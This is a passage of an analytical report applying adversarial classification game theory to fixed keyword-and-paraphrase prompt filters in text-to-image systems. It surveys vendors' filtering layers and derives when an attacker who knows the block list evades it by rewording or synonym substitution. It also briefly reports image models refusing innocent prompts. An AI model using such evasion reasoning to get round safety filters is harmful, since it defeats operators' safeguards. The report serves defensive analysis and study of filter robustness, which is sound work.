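# Does a fixed keyword-and-paraphrase prompt filter lose to an attacker who anticipates it? Adversarial classification theory applied to text-to-image systems

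## What is a prompt filter, and why can filtering be treated as a game?

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt filter checks the prompt before the system generates anything. The simplest kind refuses any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a forbidden list. Operators use such filters to prevent pornographic, violent or politically sensitive pictures. People who want those pictures have a reason to reword their prompts, so the filter faces opponents who adapt to it. Computer scientists call the study of this situation adversarial classification, which Dalvi, Domingos, Mausam, Sanghai and Verma set out in 2004. The question here is whether a fixed list must lose to someone who anticipates it.

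### From prompt to picture

Many recent generators have two main parts, as Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Latent Guard*. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long series of numbers that captures much of its meaning. Guided by those numbers, a diffusion model then starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. Other generators are autoregressive, meaning they build the picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the prompt and the pieces already in place, much as a chatbot writes word by word. OpenAI adopted the autoregressive method in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator embedded in the GPT-4o model, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3, which was a separate system.

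In either design, the picture depends on what the prompt describes and only loosely on its exact wording. "Car" and "automobile" lead to much the same picture, but a program that compares strings of letters treats them as unrelated.

Operators can put a check at several points along this route. The word list comes first and uses the fewest resources. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, distinguish it from the learned text classifier, a model trained on many labelled prompts that sorts new ones by learned features instead of spelling. Such a classifier usually returns a score, and the operator sets the score at which the system refuses a prompt. Zhang and colleagues add that these classifiers perform poorly on kinds of risky content missing from their training data.

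A third option is a language-model judge, a large language model that reads the whole prompt and decides whether it breaks the operator's policy. It can take context into account, but every request requires running a large model, and Liu and colleagues consider that much computation a serious drawback.

The last possible check comes after generation, when an image checker examines the finished picture before the user sees it. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how often image generators refuse innocent requests, mentions the safety checker for the open model Stable Diffusion, which masks sexual and similar content. Blocking the prompt instead would save the operator the computation used to generate the picture. Developers can also alter the generator by training it to refuse or by removing its ability to depict certain things.

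### The fixed filter

The filter at issue is the plainest of these. Let B, the block list, be a finite set of strings: the sensitive words the defender wants to stop, together with every paraphrase the defender has added. For a prompt x, the rule is

block x if at least one string in B occurs in x; otherwise pass x to the generator.

One match is enough to block a prompt, whatever else the prompt contains, and the same prompt always gets the same result. "Fixed" means that the defender chooses B before deploying the filter and does not change it afterwards.

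Microsoft documents a similar component for Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models. A customer can enter up to 10,000 terms in one list, each up to 1,000 characters long. If the list is set to block prompts, a prompt that matches a term gets an error message instead of an answer. The customer marks each term as either an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can match many spellings but still depends on the form of the text, not its meaning. Customers can also edit their lists, and a new term takes effect in about five minutes, so a real list is fixed only between edits.

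Because a word list ignores context, it can block innocent prompts. Midjourney, which runs a popular image generator, blocked the word "arrest" after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread online in March 2023. The word has many legitimate uses, as The Decoder noted in *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, and the list blocked those too. Blocking an innocent prompt is called a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is called a false negative.

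"Paraphrase set" means different things for the defender and the attacker. The defender's is a finite set of alternative expressions added to B alongside the original word, while the attacker's is a stock of expressions that could replace that word in a prompt. *Latent Guard* contains an example of the attacker's kind. Liu and colleagues assembled 723 harmful concepts and had a language model write prompts around them. For one test, they replaced each concept with a synonym to see whether a filter that listed only the concept would still catch the prompt. If a defender copied those synonyms into a block list, they would become a paraphrase set in the defender's sense. Even if the two sets overlap heavily, an attacker needs only one usable expression that the defender left out.

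### Which services use which checks

Midjourney is the clearest example of a service that once relied on a word list. According to PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), the system rejected prompts with words such as "placenta" or "cervix" and sometimes locked out users who tried them. David Holz, the company's founder, called the ban provisional. With version 5.1 of its model, Midjourney replaced the list with what it called an AI moderator. The Decoder reported that the moderator ran a quick scan of the prompt, and that a user who objected to the result could have a stronger model review it. Because this review was expensive, Midjourney capped unsuccessful objections at 25 a day.

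In 2024, Liu and colleagues nevertheless listed Midjourney and Leonardo.ai among the services that appeared to use blacklists, but warned that companies disclose little about their safety measures. Midjourney's announcement is better evidence, and a refusal message that GZERO Media received in 2024 also mentioned an "AI moderator". Midjourney says in its current *Community Guidelines* that it automatically blocks some text and image inputs, but does not disclose how.

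Liu and colleagues report that DALL·E 3, released in 2023, combines blacklists, language-model processing and image classification. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a different set of layers and mentions no word list. A language model first checks the request against policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about the intent of prompts, checks all text and images before they reach the generator, and then checks the finished picture.

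Google's documents are less clear. In its *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, the error message for a rejected prompt refers to "sensitive words", which suggests a list. But the same guidelines describe numerical scores for a dozen text categories, from violence to politics, and such scores come from classifiers. Google does not explain which mechanism triggers the message. It describes three ways a request to its Gemini image models can fail: the model declines, a filter blocks the prompt, or a filter blocks the result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) mentions "safety filtering" but gives no detail.

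Current products still use word lists as one layer among several. According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI's default protections include blocklists, classifiers and automatic prompt rewriting. For image models, its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm check both prompts and images, while those for profanity and depictions of public figures check only prompts. Customers can add their own lists or turn on Microsoft's ready-made list of English profanities. For OpenAI's gpt-image-1, Microsoft also mentions a blocklist of people the model must not portray photorealistically. Adobe checks prompts against a list too, but in *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* it cautions against extensive block lists on the grounds that generative models do not understand nuance.

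None of these current documents describes a service that depends on a word list alone. If the fixed list is easy to beat, one layer has failed, and the other layers determine whether the harmful picture reaches the user. Replacing the list does not always stop a system from blocking prompts because of single words, though. Cheng and colleagues found that some image models rely heavily on sensitive keywords whatever the context. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL·E 3 refused a request for a tutorial on blowing things up with fireworks in the video game Minecraft, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

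### Why filtering is a game

Email spam provides an example, with invented numbers. A mail operator finds the word "free" in 60 of every 100 spam messages from the past month and in 2 of every 100 ordinary ones, so the operator blocks the word and expects to stop 60 percent of spam. The spammers notice that their mail no longer arrives and write "no charge" instead. A month later, "free" appears in 5 of every 100 spam messages, and the filter stops 5 percent. The operator's count was correct, but it came from messages written before spammers had a reason to avoid the word.

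The same caution is needed for any test that uses prompts written before the filter went into service. OpenAI gives this caution about its own results for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which apply to a fixed set of adversarial prompts.

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. In the spam example, the players are the operator and the sender. The sender's payoff depends on the gain from evasion (G), which is what the sender gains when a message passes the filter, and the modification cost (W), which is the effort, money, risk or persuasive force the sender loses by changing the message. The operator loses something with every false negative or false positive.

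Suppose that G is 10, that using "no charge" instead of "free" lowers the sender's payoff by 2 because it attracts fewer customers, and that the operator loses 10 whenever spam gets through. Suppose also that listing either phrase blocks the same amount of innocent mail, and that the operator can tolerate listing only one. The payoffs below leave out the constant loss from blocked innocent mail.

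| | Operator lists "free" | Operator lists "no charge" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender writes "free" | sender 0, operator 0 | sender 10, operator −10 |
| Sender writes "no charge" | sender 8, operator −10 | sender −2, operator 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the operator lists "free", the sender's best response is "no charge", which has a payoff of 8 instead of 0. The operator's best response is then to list "no charge" instead, which makes "free" the sender's best response again, and the cycle repeats.

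A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No single cell of the table is an equilibrium, but one exists if the players may choose at random. In that equilibrium, the operator lists "free" with probability 0.6 and the sender writes "free" half the time. Each side then expects the same payoff from either of its options. On average, the sender earns 4 and the operator loses 5.

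These figures depend heavily on the order of moves. If the operator must commit to one list and the sender can find out which, the sender picks the other phrase, and the operator loses the full 10 whichever list it chose. If the operator can wait until the sender has committed to a phrase, it blocks that phrase and loses nothing. Moving last is an advantage in this game, but not in every game. For example, a threat to close offenders' accounts, like the one in Midjourney's guidelines, deters only people who learn of it before they act.

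The spam game carries over to image prompts with small changes, though applying it to the fixed list is this report's own extension. The attacker is a user who wants a forbidden picture, and W includes any loss to the user when a reworded prompt produces a picture further from the one they wanted. The defender can still err by allowing forbidden pictures or by refusing permitted requests, and reducing one error often increases the other. OpenAI (2025) tested 4o image generation on conversations from outside testers who had tried to break its safeguards. Blocks on prompts and pictures kept the output within policy in 95.5 percent of cases and avoided wrongly refusing permitted requests in 94.1 percent. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first figure to 97.1 percent and lowered the second to 85.6 percent.

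A defender with a fixed list moves first and cannot move again. The attacker moves last, and often more than once, because each refusal reveals something about the filter. In its message for a rejected Imagen prompt, Google suggests rephrasing it, and Adobe's *Prompts can't be processed* advises users to reword in line with its guidelines. This advice makes sense for users whose innocent prompts were blocked by mistake, but attackers receive it too. An anticipating attacker, who knows or correctly predicts the filter in force and chooses the easiest way past it, may not need even the first refusal.

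In the spam table, an unlisted phrase cost the sender 2, well below the gain of 10. If it had cost 12, the sender would have had no reason to use it, and the fixed list would still have worked.

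## What did Dalvi and colleagues prove and measure?

The spammer in that table compares the cost of an edit with the value of getting through. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) built a general model of filtering around this comparison. They worked out the best attack on one widely used kind of spam filter, then the filter's best response, and tested both on real email. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the start of the research field to this work.

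### The players and their payoffs

In the model, an instance x is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For email, a feature might be whether a particular word occurs. Each instance is either malicious, written +, or innocent, written −. Innocent and malicious instances follow different probability distributions, P(x|−) and P(x|+).

The first player, Classifier, uses past examples to learn a function C that classifies every instance as + or −. The second player, Adversary, chooses a function A that replaces each malicious instance x with A(x), which may be x itself. Adversary cannot alter innocent instances.

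Classifier's payoff, U_C(c, y), depends on the verdict c and the true class y. It is positive when the two agree and typically negative when they differ. Classifier may also have to pay to measure a feature. In counter-terrorism, one of the paper's examples, measurement can take many staff and expensive equipment. Reading the words of an email costs almost nothing, so the email experiments did not test this part of the model.

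Adversary's payoff, U_A(c, y), is positive when a malicious instance is classified as − and zero for all innocent instances. Adversary's net payoff is U_A(c, y) minus the modification cost, W(x, x′). This cost is the sum of Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′), the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′, over all the changes.

The expected payoffs, summed over every combination of instance and class, are:

Classifier: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − measurement costs]

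Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Both expressions contain C(A(x)), the classifier's verdict on the instance Adversary sends, so neither player can choose well without some belief about what the other is doing. Learning methods for data that drift over time already existed, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that those methods do not account for drift that depends on the classifier.

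In this notation, the gain from evasion is G = U_A(−,+) − U_A(+,+). Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows all of the other's parameters. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, but expect that each side can make a rough guess.

### One theorem and an open question

Theorem 2.1 covers only games in which Adversary's cost of changing any instance x into another instance x′ is either one unit or infinite, meaning the change is impossible. It states that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, and that an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of instances. Dalvi and colleagues omitted the proof for lack of space.

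A calculation that is polynomial in the number of instances can still be impractical, because n yes-or-no features give 2ⁿ possible instances. With 50 features, there are more than a thousand trillion. The calculation also requires the exact probability of every instance, which neither player will have.

With general costs, an equilibrium is far harder to compute. A classifier assigns a verdict to each instance. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 instances and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, a number 309 digits long. The best general algorithms known to Dalvi and colleagues could take time exponential in the number of available strategies, and so triply exponential in the number of features. The researchers also objected that an equilibrium strategy assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which they considered highly unrealistic here. Game theory gives no guidance on how to play against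 an opponent who does not.

For these reasons, Dalvi and colleagues left open whether the general game has equilibria and what form they take. Existence is the easier question, since John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise, as the operator and the sender did in the spam table. Finding a usable equilibrium is harder, though Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) later did so for a related game in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*.

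Dalvi and colleagues analysed a sequence of moves instead. Classifier first trains as though nobody tampers with the data. Adversary then computes the best attack on that classifier, and Classifier computes the best reply. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) calls the procedure "forward myopic", and Dritsoula and colleagues object that it lets each player adapt only once.

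### The cheapest disguise

The classifier under attack is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It learns by counting. At the rates in the earlier spam example, 60 percent against 2, the word "free" multiplies the odds of spam by 30. The method is naive because it multiplies such ratios as though words occurred independently of one another. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, the log odds of the message:

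LO(x) = ln[P(+)/P(−)] + Σ ln[P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−)]

The filter blocks a message when blocking has the higher expected payoff, which happens when LO(x) exceeds the threshold

LT = ln{[U_C(−,−) − U_C(+,−)] / [U_C(+,+) − U_C(−,+)]}.

In the experiments, the filter scored 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a missed spam message. When it lost 10 points for blocking an innocent message, it blocked only if it estimated the odds of spam at more than 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85 percent. When the penalty was 1,000 points, the threshold rose to about 500 to 1.

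Dalvi and colleagues call the distance between the two quantities the gap:

gap(x) = LO(x) − LT

A positive gap means that the filter blocks the message, and its size is the amount by which Adversary must lower the log odds. Each possible edit has a price and lowers the log odds by some amount. Let δ(i, v) equal 1 if Adversary changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise, and let Δ(i, v) be the resulting drop in log odds. Adversary's problem is then an integer program, an optimisation in which the unknowns must be whole numbers:

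minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) · δ(i, v)

subject to Σ Δ(i, v) · δ(i, v) ≥ gap(x), with at most one new value for each feature.

The solution is the minimum-cost camouflage, MCC(x): the cheapest modified version of x that the filter lets through. Adversary's whole strategy follows from it:

A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter blocks x and W(x, MCC(x)) < G; otherwise A(x) = x.

An invented example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0. One edit costs 1 and lowers the log odds by 1.2, another costs 2 and lowers them by 1.6, and a third costs 3 and lowers them by 3.0. The first edit gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, but starting with it raises the total cost. The first two edits together lower the log odds by only 2.8, so the spammer also needs the third, for a total of at least 4, when the third alone would have been enough at a cost of 3. If G is 5, the spammer makes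 the third edit and sends the message, but if G is 2, the spammer sends it unaltered and the filter blocks it.

Choosing the best combination of such edits is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag of limited capacity as profitably as possible. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by rounding log odds to whole steps. Let F(i, w) be the least cost of lowering the log odds by w steps using only the first i features. Then F(i, w) is 0 when w is zero or less, and F(0, w) is infinite when w is positive. In all other cases,

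F(i, w) = minimum over v of [F(i − 1, w − Δ(i, v)) + Wᵢ(xᵢ, v)],

where leaving the feature alone is one of the choices. A computer stores each value and never calculates it twice, a technique called dynamic programming. The running time grows at most in proportion to the gap, measured in steps, multiplied by the total number of feature values. Finer steps make the answer more precise and the calculation slower. Dalvi and colleagues also give a quick test, based on how far each unit of cost can lower the log odds, that identifies some messages not worth disguising.

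*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) computes the same quantity, a minimal evasion cost, for phishing detectors. If some phishing attempts can each get through with a single change at the lowest available cost, their evasion cost cannot rise above that minimum unless the defender alters the features or raises the cost of the changes.

### A classifier that expects the disguise

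Classifier's reply begins with the observation that the attack changes only one of the probabilities that naive Bayes uses. The share of spam stays the same, and so does the distribution of innocent mail. What changes is P(x′|+), the probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′. After the attack it becomes

P_A(x′|+) = [sum of P(x|+) over every other x with A(x) = x′] + I(x′) · P(x′|+).

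The bracket counts spam that Adversary changed into x′ to disguise it. The last term counts spam that was x′ from the start and stayed that way. I(x′) is 1 if Adversary would leave x′ unchanged, either because plain naive Bayes already passes it or because every disguise would cost at least G. Otherwise it is 0, since Adversary would have changed the message.

The adversary-aware classifier puts P_A in place of P and compares the odds with the same threshold as before. (One line of the paper's pseudocode has U_C(−,+) where this rule needs U_C(+,−), apparently a misprint.)

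A small example, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Of 1,000 emails, 200 are spam. The filter looks only for the words "free" and "meeting". Spammers must keep "free" in their emails but can add "meeting". They gain 20 when an email gets through and lose 1 when they add "meeting". With so few kinds of message, the filter can use the counts directly, without naive Bayes.

| Words in the message | Ordinary mail | Spam as first written | Spam after the attack |
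|---|---|---|---|
| "free" only | 10 | 150 | 0 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 5 | 10 | 160 |
| "meeting" only | 485 | 10 | 10 |
| neither | 300 | 30 | 30 |

With a penalty of 10 for blocking ordinary mail, the filter blocks a message only when the odds that it is spam are above 5.5 to 1. Before the spammers change anything, only messages in the first row qualify, at 15 to 1. The filter blocks those 150 spam messages and 10 ordinary ones, and misses the other 50 spam messages. The spammers then add "meeting" to the 150 blocked messages, and the filter misses all 200 spam messages.

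A classifier designed to anticipate this attack uses the last column. Messages with both words are now spam at odds of 32 to 1, so it blocks them. Messages with "free" alone are no longer spam, so it lets them pass. It misses 40 spam messages and blocks 5 ordinary ones, fewer of each than the original filter did before the attack.

The sum in the bracket is the difficult part to compute for a realistic filter, because there are too many possible spam messages to check whether x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for each one. Dalvi and colleagues shorten the search with two observations. First, undoing any single edit in a lowest-cost disguise must make the filter block the message again, since otherwise the edit was unnecessary. Second, if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for any partly disguised version of that message. If the partly disguised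 version had a lower-cost one, the original could have used it too. This step requires the triangle inequality, meaning that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value.

Together these facts let Classifier examine edits one at a time and calculate lower and upper bounds for the sum. It blocks the message if the lower bound pushes the odds past the threshold, and lets the message pass if the upper bound does not. In the experiments, the lower bound alone worked well.

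### The spam experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested both strategies on two collections of email. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues had assembled the first, Ling-Spam, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. It contained 2,412 messages sent to a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of the researchers had received. The researchers acknowledged that the list's messages kept more closely to one topic than most people's mail. The second collection, Email-Data, contained 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. For cross-validation, Dalvi and colleagues split each collection into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine.

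Adversary earned 20 for every spam message that got through, under three different rules for editing:

- Adding words. Adversary could only add words to a message, at a cost of 1 each.
- Adding length. Adversary could again only add words, but paid 0.1 per character.
- Synonyms. Adversary could replace a word only with one of its synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

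In effect, these rules gave Adversary a budget of about 20 words or 200 characters per message. The table shows the errors on Ling-Spam when the penalty for blocking an innocent message was 10.

| Condition | Plain naive Bayes: spam missed | Plain naive Bayes: innocent blocked | Adversary-aware: spam missed | Adversary-aware: innocent blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched mail | 94 | 2 | not reported | not reported |
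| Words added | 481 | 2 | 93 | 0 |
| Length added | 477 | 2 | 94 | 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 2 | 164 | 1 |

The filter performed respectably on unaltered mail, catching 387 of the 481 spam messages, or 80 percent. Androutsopoulos and colleagues caught 78 percent with their best settings when they treated blocking an innocent message as nine times as bad as missing a spam message. When an attacker who knew the filter's probabilities added words to the test messages, the same filter caught no spam. It was not retrained or otherwise changed between the two tests.

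The adversary-aware classifier undid almost all of that damage when Adversary could only add text. The synonym scenario was harder for both Adversary and the adversary-aware classifier. Plain naive Bayes still caught 73 spam messages after the replacements, perhaps because many words have few synonyms or none that help. The adversary-aware classifier missed 164 spam messages, 70 more than plain naive Bayes had missed on unaltered mail. Of the three scenarios, replacing words is the closest to rewording an image prompt, and it is the one in which the adversary-aware classifier recovered least.

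The synonym scenario also has the least believable costs. Dalvi and colleagues introduced it for spammers who want to preserve the meaning of their messages, but they set the cost of every synonym at 1 and report no test of whether the edited emails still made sense to a reader. A word with several senses has WordNet synonyms that fit only some of them, so nobody knows how many of the 408 messages that got past the filter would still have sold anything.

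Higher penalties for blocking innocent mail made the filters less likely to block mail. With a penalty of 1,000, plain naive Bayes missed 165 spam messages when the mail was unaltered and 414 after synonym replacement, compared with 229 for the adversary-aware classifier after the same replacement. When the attacker could add words, naive Bayes missed 481 and the adversary-aware classifier missed 164.

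The paper presents its main results as average payoffs, but the counts of missed spam are much firmer evidence, because at this penalty the payoffs depend heavily on a single email. With words added, the adversary-aware classifier's total payoff over the 2,893 messages is 1,635 higher than the plain filter's. Catching 317 more spam messages accounts for 634 of that. The other 1,001 comes from one innocent message that the plain filter blocked and the adversary-aware classifier did not. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had found the same sensitivity in their own tests, where at a weight of 999 one blocked innocent message was enough to make their filter worse than having no filter.

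The fall in false positives is also based on very few messages, since there were only two false positives to begin with. Dalvi and colleagues explain it as they explain the "free" row in the invented example. The adversary is unlikely to send obvious spam unaltered, so a message that arrives looking like obvious spam is probably innocent. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, found the effect again on a larger collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 were spam. Their adversary could add at most one word to a message. They found that a classifier that modelled this adversary had significantly fewer false positives than plain naive Bayes, and they give the same reason as Dalvi and colleagues.

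On Email-Data, where more than half the messages were spam, the attacks drove the plain filter's average payoff below zero, meaning it lost more from its mistakes than it gained from its correct decisions. The adversary-aware classifier still identified a large percentage of the spam in every scenario. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both classifiers on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate ordinary changes in mail that aren't caused by an adversary. The results were only marginally worse than when the classifiers were trained on Email-Data.

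Neither side needed much computing power. When Adversary could add words or substitute synonyms, computing either side's strategy took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. The slowest calculation was Adversary's strategy when it was penalized by the character, which took about half a second.

### Playing more than one round

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with Adversary allowed only to add words. At the start of each round, Adversary trained a naive Bayes model on Classifier's verdicts from the previous round and computed the best attack on that model. Classifier also knew the model, so it worked out the attack and adjusted to it before judging the mail.

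The adversary-aware classifier did significantly better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium. With a penalty of 1,000, Classifier's average payoff alternated between two values because of words typical of innocent mail. When Adversary added these words to spam, they became signs of spam, so Adversary dropped them in the next round. Once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again, and Adversary went back to using them.

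The invented example goes through the same cycle. Once Classifier blocks messages with both words and passes those with "free" but not "meeting", spammers stop adding "meeting". If Classifier foresees this, it goes back to blocking messages with "free" but not "meeting", and spammers go back to adding "meeting". If Classifier always adjusts before judging the mail, the number of spam messages it misses alternates between 40 and 50 each round for as long as the game lasts.

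Much of the result depends on the timing in the phrase "before judging the mail." In every round, Classifier moved last and predicted the attack correctly because it knew the model Adversary had used. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi later defined a game with a similar order, in which the adversary commits to an attack and the defender responds after seeing it. An operator who retrains a spam filter every day may come close to the defender's position, but when a filter never changes, the attacker moves last.

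### The classifier that Adversary had in mind

In the model, Adversary knows the filter's features, probabilities and threshold exactly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But Adversary is misinformed in one respect. Under the second of the paper's five assumptions, Adversary believes that Classifier is unaware of any attack. Every disguise in the single-round experiments was the minimum-cost way past plain naive Bayes, even when the adversary-aware classifier had to judge it.

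The figures of 93 and 164 therefore describe a defender who correctly predicted an attack aimed at a different filter. They do not show how the improved classifier would fare against an anticipating attacker, who knows it is in use. Biggio and Roli warn against inferring that a classifier is robust from attacks designed for a different one, and give an example from malware detection. In 2013 two researchers reported that their most aggressive attack on a detector for malicious PDF files had succeeded with only 0.025 percent of the files, and suggested that the detector's nonlinear design made it robust. But the attack suited simpler, linear detectors, and nonlinear detectors also proved vulnerable once researchers designed attacks for them.

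The adversary-aware classifier can let through undisguised spam that plain naive Bayes blocks. This is the report's own deduction from the published equations. Let x be any spam message that plain naive Bayes blocks and that has a disguise costing less than G. Classifier expects Adversary to disguise x, so I(x) is 0. Adversary won't disguise any other spam message as x either, because a disguise has to pass plain naive Bayes and x does not. Both terms in the formula for P_A(x|+) are therefore zero, so Classifier concludes that only innocent people send x and lets it through.

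The anticipating attacker's best response to this classifier is therefore often to leave messages unchanged. In the invented example, spammers who know that the filter blocks only messages with both words send their 150 "free" messages unchanged, and the filter misses 190 of the 200 spam messages.

The Ling-Spam counts show how large the effect could be. Plain naive Bayes caught 387 spam messages, but missed all of them once Adversary could add words, so Adversary had a worthwhile disguise for each one. If the adversary-aware classifier measures the same features, it would let all 387 through in their original form. That is at least 80 percent of the spam, compared with the 19 percent it missed in the experiment. Dalvi and colleagues did not run this test.

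Dalvi and colleagues did defend the assumption for the repeated game. The naive Bayes model that Adversary trained in each round performed about as well as the classifier it imitated, so they argued that Adversary was not attacking a weakened opponent. But they trained the imitation on the current round's mail and verdicts. Two filters can perform equally well on that mail and still disagree about messages that nobody is sending yet, which are the messages an attacker would look to for a way through.

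Smaller departures from the predicted behaviour can matter too. In the model, Adversary stops at the working disguise that takes the least effort, while Biggio and Roli think it more reasonable to expect attackers to make a message look as innocent as they can within their limits. A spammer who adds one word more than necessary may produce a message that is not the least-effort disguise of anything, so the adversary-aware classifier has no particular basis for treating it as disguised spam. Naveiro and colleagues tested a related departure by varying their simulated attacker's beliefs about how likely the filter was to block each message. A classifier that treated those beliefs as known lost accuracy when they differed widely from what it had assumed, while one that allowed for uncertainty lost less.

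None of this rules out a classifier that does well against an attacker who anticipates it. Dalvi and colleagues put the search for one first on their list of future work. They proposed finding Adversary's best strategy against the adversary-aware classifier, then Classifier's best reply to that strategy, and so on indefinitely. They called how far this could be done analytically "a key open question".

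## When does an attacker who knows the list get past it?

An attacker who knows a fixed block list only has to find a prompt that contains no match, still produces the picture, and takes no more effort than the picture is worth to them. They don't need the table of word probabilities and the integer program used to work out the best attack on naive Bayes. The analysis below is this report's own extension of the game that Dalvi and colleagues defined.

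### The lowest-cost rewrite

Let p be the prompt a user would write if there were no filter. Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call the equivalent email the spammer's "ideal instance". They assume that it does everything the spammer wants and that any departure from it costs something. A rewrite q is acceptable if the generator turns it into the picture the user wanted, or one close enough to be worth having. The modification cost W(p, q) again includes any loss of quality in the picture. Then

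c_B(p) = the minimum of W(p, q) over all acceptable rewrites q that contain no string in B.

The prompt p counts as a rewrite of itself at zero cost, so c_B(p) is 0 if the filter lets p through. If no acceptable rewrite passes, c_B(p) is infinite. Otherwise a lowest cost exists, because a real system limits prompt length and the number of possible prompts is therefore finite.

Lowd and Meek defined the same quantity for classifiers in general and called it the minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of any instance that the classifier labels innocent. Dalvi and colleagues would call c_B(p) the cost of the minimum-cost camouflage.

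The criterion is that an attacker who knows B gets past the filter on p exactly when c_B(p) < G.

To prove it, suppose that an attacker whose prompt is refused loses only the effort already spent. An acceptable rewrite that passes is worth G − W(p, q) to the attacker. A rewrite that the filter blocks, or that produces a useless picture, is worth −W(p, q), which is never more than zero. Giving up is worth zero, and so is sending p unchanged and having the filter block it.

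If c_B(p) < G, the lowest-cost acceptable rewrite that passes the filter is worth G − c_B(p). This is more than zero and beats every option that ends without the picture, so the attacker's best response gets through. If c_B(p) ≥ G, every acceptable rewrite that passes costs at least G and is worth zero or less, so the attacker does at least as well by giving up. When c_B(p) = G, the attacker is indifferent, and the tie is broken in favor of giving up, as Dalvi and colleagues do.

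Under this definition, adding entries to the list never makes the attacker's task easier. Let B′ contain everything in B and some further strings. Any rewrite that avoids all of B′ also avoids all of B, so the rewrites available under B′ are a subset of those available under B. The minimum over a subset cannot be lower, so c_B′(p) ≥ c_B(p). The adversary-aware spam filter had no such guarantee. In the invented example, it began to block messages with both "free" and "meeting" but stopped blocking those with "free" alone.

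Adding entries doesn't always make the attacker's task harder, though. A new entry raises c_B(p) only if it blocks every rewrite that passed at the old lowest cost. It changes the outcome only if the expanded list blocks every acceptable rewrite that costs less than G.

### Four substitutes

Suppose an operator receives 100 harmful requests, each of which would naturally use the word K. A picture is worth G = 10 to the attacker. The attacker can replace K with S1, S2, S3 or S4, which lowers their net gain by 1, 3, 6 or 12 respectively, including any loss of picture quality. No other rewrite produces the picture. The operator adds the words to the list one at a time, and the attacker always knows the current list.

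| Words on the list | Lowest-cost word that passes | c_B(p) | Attacker's choice | Attacker's net gain per request | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | K | 0 | write K | 10 | 100 |
| K | S1 | 1 | write S1 | 9 | 100 |
| K, S1 | S2 | 3 | write S2 | 7 | 100 |
| K, S1, S2 | S3 | 6 | write S3 | 4 | 100 |
| K, S1, S2, S3 | S4 | 12 | give up | 0 | 0 |
| K, S1, S2, S3, S4 | none | infinite | give up | 0 | 0 |

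The first three entries block nothing, because the attacker moves to the next substitute each time. They reduce the attacker's total profit from 1,000 to 400, but an operator who counted only the harmful requests that passed would see no improvement. The entry for S3 then stops all 100 requests. S4 remains unlisted, but using it would leave the attacker 2 worse off than giving up, so listing it as well changes nothing.

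If the operator stops partway, the order of the entries affects the attacker's cost. A list of K, S2 and S3 leaves the attacker S1 at a cost of 1, while an equally long list of K, S1 and S2 leaves S3 at a cost of 6. Both lists let all 100 requests through. To stop this attacker, the operator has to list K and every substitute that costs less than 10, because the attacker can use any one that is missing.

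### Why extra words don't help

Naive Bayes fails in a different way, because enough words typical of innocent mail can outweigh the suspicious ones, as the Ling-Spam tests showed. A block list ignores innocent words, so it blocks any prompt that contains K, no matter how many harmless words surround it.

Computer scientists call this property monotonicity. Each string in B defines a feature that is 1 if the string occurs in the prompt and 0 if it does not, and f(x) is 1 when the filter blocks x and 0 when it does not. A classifier is monotone if changing features from 0 to 1 never changes its verdict from 1 to 0. A block list is monotone because f(x) is 1 whenever at least one feature is 1.

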